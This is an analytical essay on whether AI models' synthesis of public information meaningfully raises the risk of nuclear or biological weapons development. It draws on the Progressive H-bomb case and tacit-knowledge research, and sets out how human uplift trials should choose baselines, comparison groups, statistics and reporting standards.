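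The judge thought that the article might help a medium-sized country move faster by steering it away from blind alleys, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide. As an example, he described how French physicists in the late 1930s overlooked a seemingly elementary point about chain reactions, which no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. On this view, a good synthesis is valuable because it saves people from mistakes, and a model could offer that to experts as well as beginners.

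The judge answered the claim that the information was easy to obtain by noting that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. This was a weaker argument, because he says elsewhere in the ruling that building one takes a large and sophisticated industry. A country might have understood the design and still lacked the factories.

The ban did not last. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* reports that other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and the article appeared in November 1979. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit had dismissed the appeal on October 1, so no higher court fully tested the argument about synthesised public information.

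By then the government had given Morland confirmation, which the Livermore physicists had lacked while they worked. Hans Bethe, an eminent physicist, stated for the government that parts of the article described the essential design of such weapons. Anyone who read about the case could conclude that Morland was broadly right. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression can backfire in this way, because an adversary may infer that a concealed idea is worth having. AI developers face a similar problem whenever a model refuses a question that looks harmless.

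Neither episode shows how many people have failed because the information was scattered. Livermore picked exceptional physicists, and Morland is famous because he succeeded. Anyone who tried the same thing and gave up left no court record. The episodes do show that able and persistent people sometimes succeeded, after months or years of work. A model could therefore make a difference, mainly for people with less ability or patience.

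### How much of the work a model removes

Judge Warren's account of what Morland needed is a useful guide to what a model would have to supply. Speed is the easiest to supply, because a deep-research agent can search and read far more quickly than a person. The agent may read its sources carelessly, as Walters and colleagues showed, but it can still save a great deal of time if the user checks the important points.

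Models can also do some of the selecting and combining. Detkov and colleagues found this for short chains of facts in the prompt, but those facts were invented, and real documents are messier.

There is less evidence that models can supply the right questions. Deep research benchmarks give the agent a task that somebody has already thought through, whereas Morland had to work out for himself what he needed to know. A user can ask a model what to ask next. A test would better measure how well models suggest questions if it began with a vague goal and a person who knew little about the subject, rather than a well-written question.

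Then someone has to decide whether the answer is right. Wellerstein suspects that the hardest part of designing a nuclear weapon, now that the basic physics is known, is being confident that it will work as expected. American and Soviet designers got their confidence from thousands of test explosions. A model that combines sources into a plausible plan does not provide that confidence, and a novice would struggle to notice one wrong step in a convincing answer. An expert would be more likely to spot it but would need less help. The people who gain most may therefore be those with enough training to catch the errors but too little to do the work alone.

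A model could still give its user some confidence by reacting to their ideas. Livermore's managers thought that a surprised expression from someone who knew the answer would be enough to spoil their experiment. A model can provide similar feedback whenever the user asks, but how useful that feedback is depends on whether the model has enough information to judge the idea. A model would have had little basis for judging a secret weapon design, but it might do considerably better in a field where the relevant experiments have been published.

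OpenAI set its threshold for known weapons in case a model could help a novice, but setting a threshold does not show that any model can. The evidence so far supports a limited version of the premise, in which models take over much of the searching and reading and some of the combining. Only experiments with people can show whether users then achieve more.

Those experiments would also need to measure speed and access separately. Warren worried about speed, because he thought a country might get the bomb sooner and that a delay can be decisive in war. Thresholds that refer to novices are mostly about access, meaning whether people succeed who otherwise never would have. A model might cut an expert's work from three years to one but still leave a beginner unable to do it.

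A model that can synthesise information can do so for good and bad actors alike. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends asking how much new information would help each group, then disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad actors. The paper is about research results, but its advice seems to apply to new combinations of old results too, since these are also new information. Developers can restrict access in a way that a published article cannot, by letting vetted scientists ask questions that the model refuses from everyone else.

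Their other recommendation, to anticipate the hazard before doing the work, is harder to apply to AI models. A scientist usually has some idea of what an experiment might produce, but a developer doesn't know which of countless combinations of information its users will ask for. The developer would have to anticipate kinds of result instead, which again means naming the harm.

### Whether this was the obstacle that mattered

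Even if a model removes all the labour of combining sources, it won't cause a catastrophe that another obstacle was preventing. For nuclear weapons, there probably was another obstacle. The National Security Archive describes access to the necessary materials as still the most significant barrier to the spread of these weapons. The Livermore report estimated that the plant to produce the materials would cost about $60 million in 1960s money, plus about $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred, which is far more than the three physicists' reading cost.

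Frank also doubted that documents could convey everything a weapons designer knows. He said that after the Second World War many people believed the atomic bomb had a secret that could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper, but most technical people thought knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer. The Archive connects his remark with tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly write down. If tacit knowledge is the real obstacle, combining every public document may not be enough.

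Biology may be different, since Lewis and colleagues write that security concern there is increasingly about information and less about materials. But this shift doesn't show what would stop an attacker, and someone with perfect instructions might still fail in the lab.

An experiment on a harmless task of similar difficulty could help to settle this. Researchers could divide volunteers with the same training into three groups. One would get a pile of relevant documents, another the same documents and a model to help, and the third a clear guide in which an expert had already combined everything useful. If the group with the guide did no better than the group with only the documents, combining the documents was not much of an obstacle for people with that training. If the guide helped a lot and the model helped about as much, the model removed most of that obstacle. All three groups would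 have to carry out the task, because a large difference between their written plans might disappear when they tried to make the plans work.

The value of such an experiment would still depend on how closely the harmless task resembled the dangerous one. Records of real attempts could help. They would directly support the premise if they showed an attacker who had the materials, equipment and practical skill but failed because he never found or understood something publicly available. If most attempts failed for lack of materials or practical skill, a threshold for information synthesis would apply to the wrong step. The main obstacle could also differ between a lone amateur and a well-funded group, so a developer would need to say which it had in mind before deciding how much the evidence supported a threshold.

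## The objection that synthesis adds nothing new

People who doubt that models make anyone more dangerous often say that the information is all on the internet anyway. They might mean that the dangerous information is already public, that people could combine it long before chatbots, or that a lack of information was never what stopped attackers. Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a model might combine information in a way nobody had published and still be no help to someone who couldn't work in a laboratory.

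### The information is already public

Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* (New York Times, April 2026) described more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots gave biosecurity experts information about making or using such weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, according to the news site SFist.

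The companies' replies in the article itself (reprinted in full in The Star, 2026) were narrower. All three companies said that the chats did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Only Google said that the information in its own chats was public. OpenAI said something similar about a different case, in which police in India had accused a man of planning an attack and an investigator said the man had consulted ChatGPT. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said that plausible-sounding text is very different from what a person would need to act.

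Sanderford's reply is about whether the plan worked and Google's is about whether it was public, so either could be true without the other. Google's reply also leaves open whether the chatbot had found one public page or combined several into something new. Google could settle the question by identifying a single page that contained all the information, but that would draw attention to the page. The distinction also matters in law, since some AI laws exempt information that is already public.

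People outside the companies have made the same claim. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that much, if not all, of the relevant information is available to anyone with "above average search capabilities". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quotes an American commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk because they provided nothing beyond what was already on the internet.

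The Bulletin's claim covers only people with above average search skills, which many people don't have. Someone who finds the right pages must also understand them, decide which to believe and combine them correctly. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from AI, sees "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between asking a model one question and searching for the pieces, probably without success. His view that the search would probably fail is only an opinion, but Scale Labs reports that novices with models consistently did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with internet search.

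A reader also can't learn from a public page what else to ask. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, told the Times that it had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Judge Warren believed that knowing what to ask was part of Morland's skill, and Relman's experience suggests that a model can sometimes supply that knowledge. But a confidentiality agreement prevented Relman from naming the chatbot, so outsiders can't easily check his account.

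### People and search engines already combine it

Reviewers and textbook authors combined scattered findings long before language models existed, and search engines make their work easy to find. Librarians help people who aren't sure what they are looking for. Nobody proposes special safeguards for skilled librarians, so it may seem odd to propose them for a model that does similar work.

One answer is that a model synthesises information much faster than an expert and fits the result to the person asking. An expert might spend months on a review of how to protect fruit trees in winter, and would write it once for all readers. The owner of the lemon tree wants to know what to do about her own heater, and what to try next if the first suggestion fails. A model can answer both questions in a minute.

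A good librarian can also answer follow-up questions, but might wonder why someone keeps asking alarming ones. The editor of a review can remove a dangerous passage. When a model does their work, these informal checks disappear unless the developer replaces them. This weakens the comparison with librarians as an argument against safeguards.

But follow-up questions have limits. Transformer's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool that predicts protein structures, and understood little of the results. Claude could explain the terms, but the writer thought that piecing together enough information to do anything with would still be exhausting.

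Olvera, a sceptic, accepts in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a model can connect ideas across disciplines faster than any literature search. This is only a difference of degree, but thresholds are often meant for differences of degree. For example, the danger of drink-driving rises gradually with the amount of alcohol in the driver's body, and lawmakers set the legal limit at a point where the danger has become too great.

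The difference in degree matters if it changes what people manage to do. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to combine some scattered information using a search engine and ten succeed. A model might only let those ten finish in a week instead of a year, or it might let 200 people finish. A threshold meant to keep novices from succeeding would be much easier to justify in the second case, because the model would have changed who can do the work.

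Giving more people the ability to do harm adds to the danger only if some of them want to use it. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This is reassuring about people who already have the skills, but less so about people who want to do harm and lack the skills, whom a model might equip. Nobody knows how many of them would choose a biological weapon, so a modest increase in ability across the population could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

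### Information is not the obstacle

Perhaps attackers have failed for reasons that have little to do with information. Some of the best evidence on biological weapons comes from interviews that Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, and a colleague held with former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet programmes.

In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls American scientists telling her that they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough about their agents to use them as weapons. They had started without any expertise in such weapons, but had help from leading universities. One Soviet centre recruited excellent virologists and still needed about five years to teach them weapons work, even with specialists from another facility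 training them.

She also asked a Russian scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to describe the whole process, at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would need to know. By the end he had decided it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. Experts who judge a chatbot's answers might make a similar mistake, because they can fill in missing steps without noticing that a novice couldn't.

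In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a case that comes close to testing the value of good instructions. A Russian institute designed a weapon, then sent samples and extensive protocols to a factory in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. The staff could not produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site took three more years, and reaching production took five years in all.

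The factory started with instructions from the weapon's own designers, which were probably better than anything a model could assemble from public documents. But it was trying to supply a superpower's arsenal, and a small group might settle for much less. The case is therefore stronger evidence about large programmes than about the lone attackers who worry AI developers.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives several reasons why instructions aren't enough to make a weapon. The people who write them leave out things they do without thinking, and they write for the equipment and conditions in their own laboratory. Some knowledge is spread across a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Making a weapon also takes many stages that need different skills, and a failure at one can ruin the work done at the others. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, she adds that people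 who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University worked with her on *The Anthrax Diaries*, an anthropology of biological warfare. Vogel has a related complaint, that assessments of biological threats pay too much attention to AI itself and too little to combining the strengths of people and machines. Her complaint would apply to any test of synthesis that scored the model alone.

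Olvera uses arithmetic to show why a long process is hard to complete. If a plan has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. A model that made one step certain would raise this only to about 1.6%.

But that calculation allows only one attempt at each step. If the person could try each step three times, with the same chance each time, and could tell when an attempt had failed, they would have an 87.5% chance of completing each step and about a 39% chance of completing all seven. Real attempts aren't independent, since someone who doesn't understand a mistake may keep repeating it. A model could help by explaining what went wrong, or hinder them by giving confident but bad advice.

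### How hard tacit knowledge is to get

Critics of the case for tacit knowledge as a barrier include Brent and McKelvey (2025), who wrote *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* for RAND, an American research organisation. They believe that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They examined how a Norwegian extremist carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive, along with earlier efforts to document how to produce viruses, and identified elements of success that a model could describe in words. They then questioned three 2024 models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a virus.

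The Norwegian case shows that a determined person without a weapons programme behind him can sometimes do difficult practical work. But it is a single success with chemicals, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that living organisms are much less predictable. The conversations with the models also tested the guidance they gave, not whether a novice could follow it. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) asks in its commentary whether AI meaningfully lowers the barrier or only makes the parts that people can write down look easier.

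Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay for SecureBio, that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Following a whole procedure and recognising common failures take weeks to months to learn, adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

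To show how common those skills are, they cite an estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials needed for an attack. The figures differ so much partly because a biology degree is a much less demanding standard. Most students also learn with teachers and working equipment, which someone acting in secret might not have.

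The disagreement therefore depends on what the easiest dangerous project would require. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied complete weapons programmes, while Jia and colleagues focus on producing pathogens in a laboratory. If basic skills are enough for the laboratory work but not for the rest of a weapons programme, both could be largely right. Jia and colleagues leave AI's effect on these barriers to a later essay, so their argument mainly shows that the barriers may be lower than some people think, even without AI.

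Revill and Jefferson (2023) take a middle position, arguing that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. People can learn some techniques from a video that they would struggle to learn from a written description. This makes it risky to treat the experience of programmes that ended decades ago as a permanent measure of how difficult the work is.

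There is also evidence that failures caused by bad information can be mistaken for a lack of practical skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined a trial in which models gave novices no significant overall help, and found that wrong advice from the models might partly explain the result. Better advice could have prevented at least some of the mistakes, though participants could still have failed at the practical work.

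### Marginal risk and the early studies

Each of these claims, if true, would mean that a model's marginal risk is smaller. Peppin and colleagues define this as the increase in risk from a model compared with the tools people already have, citing a 2024 paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others for the term.

The idea is useful because a dangerous answer shows what a model can provide, but not how much it adds to what people could find without it. In one early study, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how they might plan an attack. The researchers were concerned by what the students learned, but the study had no comparison group using only the internet. Peppin and colleagues point out that nobody could therefore tell how much of the information the students would have found anyway.

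Peppin and colleagues reviewed four studies of this kind and found the field immature. One study had at most 12 participants, the largest had 100, and the published account of another omitted the number of participants. Three of the four involved the same outside contractor. The studies also looked mainly at access to information, which is an early stage of the work. The reviewers want researchers to examine the whole chain, including materials, equipment and practical skills, before drawing conclusions about the risk of an attack.

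They concluded that the models available at the time did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what the internet already allowed. Their own criticism of the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. A small study can miss a real effect, so studies too weak to establish a danger may also be too weak to rule one out. They also slightly overstate the results in their table when they write that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, because the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

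Three of the paper's 13 authors, including the first and last, worked at Cohere, and another worked at Mistral. Both companies develop AI models and could benefit from lighter rules. The other authors were at universities or the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. SecureBio has an opposing interest because part of its work is evaluating biological risks. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to prefer studies whose methods outsiders can check.

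The paper also describes biological harm from AI as a future risk that it would be irresponsible to dismiss. Part of its conclusion is now out of date, because later trials found that models clearly helped novices on written tasks, though they gave no significant overall benefit in the laboratory. Those results make it harder to claim that models add nothing beyond a search engine, but they also support the advice to study the whole chain.

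### What the objection can't rule out

If the threshold requires a certain amount of uplift, a new model that adds nothing won't reach it, and its developer won't need extra safeguards. The objection would then be a reason to place that model below the threshold, but not a reason to abandon the threshold, which may still be needed even if every model so far has fallen below it.

A threshold would be pointless only if no model could ever reach it, which is a much stronger claim. The fact that the documents are public can't establish that claim, because Swanson's work on fish oil shows that public documents can together imply something nobody has stated. The existence of librarians and review articles can't establish it either, unless cheaper or better-tailored synthesis could never allow more people to succeed.

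Tacit knowledge is the best reason to think that a model's help might never be enough for an attack. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes that some skills pass between people only when they work side by side for a long time. If an attack always required such skills, improving a model's written advice wouldn't replace them. But she accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words, and wants researchers to keep observing what scientists can do with AI. The answer could therefore change as models improve.

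The objection is more damaging to a separate threshold for synthesis, because a model could reach that threshold by combining documents on a harmless subject such as fruit trees, even if it gave attackers no meaningful help.

Even within an existing threshold, testing for synthesis might not be the best use of limited time and money. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks exaggerated fears after September 11, 2001, led to costly and ineffective biosecurity projects. She would put more effort into export controls and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. Such measures can disrupt a weapons programme even if its members already have all the information they need.

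## How uplift over ordinary search is defined

Researchers can express the uplift from a model in two ways. If *p*₁ is the share of people who succeed with the model as well as the baseline tools, and *p*₀ the share who succeed with the baseline tools alone, the uplift is either of these:

- the gain, *p*₁ − *p*₀
- the ratio, *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀

If 30% succeed with a model and 20% without it, the gain is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5.

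Not everyone uses the word "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists definitions that contradict one another. For example, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift to harmful tasks and bad actors, while OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one version of a model over another, which needn't involve people. The word suggests improvement, but either formula can show that a model made people worse at the task.

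The ratio is easy to misread when hardly anyone succeeds without the model. A rise from one in a million to ten in a million is a tenfold increase, but if 1,000 people tried, probably none would succeed in either case. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is undefined. When most people already succeed, the ratio can't get very large. If 80% succeed with a search engine, a model that raises this to 100% has a ratio of only 1.25, although it lets another fifth of people succeed.

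The gain can make rare successes look negligible. Even a gain of a tenth of a percentage point would mean 1,000 more successes in a million attempts. The expected number of extra successes is the gain multiplied by the number of attempts, and nobody knows the number of attempts for severe harms. Researchers who publish both success rates at least let readers calculate the gain and the ratio.

### When information is only one stage

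Suppose a task has an information stage and a hands-on stage, and people must complete both. In this invented example, 20% of people using a search engine work out what to do, compared with 80% of people using the model. The model doesn't help with the hands-on stage, which only 5% of people in either group manage.

- Without the model: 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%
- With the model: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, or 4%

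The ratio is 4 and the gain is 3 percentage points, so if 1,000 people tried, the number of successes would rise from 10 to 40. A study that stopped after the information stage would measure the same ratio of 4, but a gain of 60 points. The hands-on stage shrinks the gain but cancels out of the ratio. If 90% of people could do the hands-on work, the ratio would still be 4 and the gain would be 54 points.

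In its strongest form, the objection from tacit knowledge is that if nobody can do the hands-on work, the overall success rate is zero in both groups and there is no uplift, however good the model's information is. But a small study can't establish that the hands-on success rate is zero. If ten people try and all ten fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that all ten would fail.

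The example also assumes that people who need the model for the first stage are as good at practical work as those who don't, but they may well be worse. If only 1% of the people who complete the first stage because of the model can do the second, overall success rises from 1% to 1.6%. But a model that explained people's mistakes as they worked might double the hands-on rate to 10%, and overall success would then reach 8%. Researchers can only find out which is closer by following people through both stages.

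### What the comparison group may use

The same model can look very useful or hardly useful, depending on the baseline. For the RAND study *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies. Some studies gave the comparison group only basic internet search, while others let it use different software or consult human experts. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so any measured benefit is relative to some earlier tool.

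Information synthesis has at least three plausible baselines. Suppose novices must answer a hard question by combining public documents on a harmless subject, and 60% succeed with the model. The figures in the table are invented.

| Tools of the comparison group | Success without the model | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021, before ChatGPT | 20% | 40 points | 3.0 |
| Today's search with AI-written answers blocked | 25% | 35 points | 2.4 |
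| Today's search as people meet it | 45% | 15 points | 1.3 |

The 2021 baseline measures how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do. The last baseline measures what this model adds for someone who already has a modern search engine, which is closer to the model's marginal risk. Blocking the AI-written answers is a practical but imperfect way to approximate the older tools, because the web has changed too.

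McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that researchers sometimes limit the comparison group to "2023 level online resources", a phrase they take from Anthropic. They point out that parts of the internet have already changed since 2023, and that people in the comparison group may read AI-written pages. Researchers can bar certain websites and search engines, but they can't easily remove the effect of what participants have already learned from chatbots.

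Researchers measuring uplift also have to stop the comparison group from using AI during the study. In a drug trial, patients who don't get the drug usually can't obtain it elsewhere, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave participants locked-down laptops and blocked both chatbots and the AI overviews in search engines. Of the 76 people in the comparison group, 4 said they had occasionally used AI anyway, and leaving them out of the analysis did not change the conclusions.

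More widespread cheating would make a model look less useful than it is. In the first row of the table, if a fifth of the comparison group secretly used the model and did as well as its official users, the group's success rate would rise from 20% to 28%, and the measured gain would fall from 40 points to 32. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested monitoring participants' use of AI, keeping the groups physically apart, and offering an amnesty at the end so participants could admit to cheating without losing their pay.

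### Frozen and moving baselines

A threshold has to work for years, so the developer must also decide whether the baseline should change as ordinary tools improve. In the next invented example, a developer releases three models in turn and sets its threshold at a gain of 25 points over the baseline. A frozen baseline is always the success rate with the tools of 2021, while a moving baseline is the success rate with the ordinary tools available just before each release. The example assumes that search engines match each model by the time the next one is released.

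| Model | Success with the model | Gain over the frozen baseline | Gain over the moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35% | 35 − 20 = 15 points | 35 − 20 = 15 points |
| Second | 50% | 50 − 20 = 30 points | 50 − 35 = 15 points |
| Third | 65% | 65 − 20 = 45 points | 65 − 50 = 15 points |

With the frozen baseline, the second model crosses the threshold, and so does every later model that is at least as good. Eventually this includes models that give users nothing they couldn't get from a free search engine. Their developers would still have to apply safeguards, even though a user could get round them by using the search engine.

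With the moving baseline, no model ever crosses the threshold, even though the share of people who can do the task has more than tripled. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem, because a series of small changes in the baseline can hide a large change in what people can do. A moving baseline also gives developers an incentive to release models, since each release makes the next model look less dangerous. Google could raise the baseline for its own models just by improving the AI answers in its search engine.

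A moving baseline makes sense for deciding whether restricting one model would achieve anything on its own. But every developer could truthfully say that its model added little to what was already available, even if their models together had made a severe harm much easier. A frozen baseline is better for detecting this combined effect. It would also suit a threshold that triggers only further tests, where unnecessary alarms do less harm.

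Developers can measure uplift against more than one comparison. Paskov and colleagues separate the control condition, which is what the comparison group uses within a study, from the baseline, which they define as a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. A developer could therefore run a trial against today's search engines and also compare the result with records of how similar people did on the same task at a fixed date, if such records exist. This second comparison would be weaker because nobody randomly assigned people to the two groups. Still, a trial of novices with ordinary tools this year could become a useful baseline for models released in 2030.

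### Separating synthesis from search

Even with a good baseline, an ordinary uplift trial can show that a model helped, but not whether it helped by finding documents or by combining them. To distinguish these, researchers could add two groups to the trial. Both would have the same fixed set of documents, but only one would have the model, and neither the participants nor the model could search for anything else.

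The table shows two invented outcomes of such a trial.

| Group | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 20% | 20% |
| Search and the model | 60% | 60% |
| Documents only | 25% | 55% |
| Documents and the model | 60% | 60% |

An ordinary trial has only the first two groups and would show a gain of 40 points in both cases. In outcome A, people who already have the documents do little better than people who have to search, and the model then adds 35 points, so combining the documents was the hard part. In outcome B, the documents alone account for most of the gain and the model adds only 5 points, so it mostly saved people a search. A threshold for information synthesis would make some sense after outcome A but very little after outcome B.

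The model might also remember relevant facts that aren't in the documents. Researchers could prevent this by inventing the subject matter, as Detkov and colleagues did when they tested models alone, or by using documents published after the model's training ended. They would also have to decide how many irrelevant documents to include. An expert who picks only the relevant ones has already done some of the work that Judge Warren credited to Morland. Adding plenty of irrelevant documents would make that work part of the test.

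It would be harder to separate combining documents from explaining them. A novice who asks what a technical term means may then combine the documents herself. Researchers could reduce this problem by writing the documents in plain language or giving everyone a glossary.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of earlier studies of weapons-related uplift with human participants. The comparisons include search alone against search with a model. None of the table's descriptions of study designs mentions a shared set of documents, but each is only a few words long.

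Their own study, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, comes a little closer. It distinguishes generative uplift, where people use a model to write a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, where they use it to improve a plan they wrote without it. People revising a plan have already done much of their searching, so revisionist uplift should depend less on retrieval. But every participant who returned for the second day had the model, so nobody revised a plan with a search engine alone, and any improvement may have come partly from the extra four hours of work.

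### Who takes part, and under what conditions

Researchers define "novice" differently. Hong and colleagues accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. About half were studying biological subjects, and nearly a fifth came from the humanities or other non-scientific fields. For most types of weapon, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a related subject but excluded anyone who had finished a degree in it. They reasoned that people with no training couldn't act on a model's advice and that people with a lot of training didn't need it.

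They also argue that including experts would inflate the measured effect. That seems wrong for a randomised trial, since both groups would contain about the same number of experts and their existing skill should cancel out. A better reason to exclude experts is that thresholds usually concern novices. But focusing on novices leaves out people with some training, who might gain most from synthesis.

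No study can recruit actual attackers, so students and professionals stand in for them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest bonuses for reaching milestones, since a real attacker might be far more persistent than someone earning an hourly wage. However, higher bonuses also give the comparison group more reason to cheat.

Participants must also know how to use the model. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift among people who had never used such tools, but more if they had six months to learn. Training only the people who get the model could exaggerate the uplift, because the training might also teach them about the subject. Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving everyone four hours of general training before assigning them to groups. Even so, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image.

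It isn't obvious how much training participants should get. A trial with little training estimates what people can do with the model now, but a developer deciding on safeguards may want to know what they will be able to do after using it for a few years. A trial meant to estimate that should probably include more training than most people get.

The time limit matters for a similar reason. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50% of people succeed with the model and 10% without it after one day, but 55% and 45% do after six months. The gain falls from 40 percentage points to 10 because many more people succeed with only a search engine when they have more time. A short trial mostly measures how much the model speeds people up, so a long one is a better test of whether it lets them do something they could not otherwise do.

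Models may change during a long trial. In Hong and colleagues' study, everyone in the model group received two new models at the same time during their eight weeks in the laboratory. The comparison between groups remained fair, but the result describes a changing set of models. Unannounced changes are worse. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model refused more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

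A trial that uses the public version of a model, with its restrictions, estimates what most users can get from it. To test for a capability threshold, researchers need a version that answers freely. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, but such models can still refuse because of their training. If participants do badly with a model that keeps refusing, the trial may be good evidence that its safeguards work, but it provides little evidence about the model's abilities.

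### Judging the results

Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, so researchers can't hide which group they are in. Confidence in AI may make some of them try harder, or trust the model when they shouldn't. Researchers can still hide the groups from the graders. In Gupta and colleagues' study, staff removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" from written plans before experts graded them. At least four experts graded each plan, and another stepped in when their scores were far apart.

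Blind grading doesn't remove every bias in favour of the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a model can raise scores just by making an answer longer or more fluent. This is a particular risk in a test of synthesis, where a well-written summary can look like a new conclusion. Graders would need to check that an answer makes the specific inference that the documents support but none of them states.

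Small samples cause a different problem, which the two-stage example illustrates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group. To detect the difference between 20% and 80% at the information stage, they would need only about a dozen. Researchers with little money may therefore end up testing the stage where the model helps most. In the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median number of participants was 110.

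A large study can also have too few successes to measure uplift precisely. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group, expecting 18.8% of people with search and 40.4% of people with models to finish the main sequence of tasks. Only about 6% of all participants finished, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's completion rate to the search group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62. That range is compatible with models seriously reducing people's chances of finishing and with models more than doubling them.

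*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study report, argues that uplift studies should give up on statistical tests and instead describe in detail how people use the model, on the grounds that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. A developer with a capability threshold does need one, at least to decide whether to add safeguards. Descriptions of where people got stuck could still help it choose the right safeguards and show whether participants were really using the model to combine sources.

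*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. This makes sense for avoiding false discoveries, but it makes a real danger easier to miss if a developer treats the absence of a significant result as permission to release a model without safeguards. The developer could instead check whether the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift is below the danger threshold, so that a small, noisy trial would not clear the model.

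A developer should choose its rule before seeing the results, so that it can't pick the more convenient figure afterwards. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material when a difference is statistically significant and amounts to at least 10% of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. They apply this rule to many separate scores, so a gain at one stage of a plan can be enough to meet it. In the invented two-stage task, the 60-point gain at the information stage would easily meet the 10% minimum, but the 3-point gain in overall success would not, even though four times as many people succeed. Choosing the rule in advance doesn't settle which of these figures is the right one to use.

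### What readers need to know about a trial

Outsiders often cannot see these choices. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that readers may not even be able to tell from a model card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests, whether participants had a day or a week. McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, to address such omissions. It has 28 criteria, and a report can earn full, half or no credit on each. For example, the developer must identify the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active. It must also state which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and when it chose them.

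*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports with the STREAM standard, which they predate. Gupta and colleagues write that no model report has met all the standard's criteria. But the criteria cover only how fully a developer describes a test, so a bad test could in principle meet them all.

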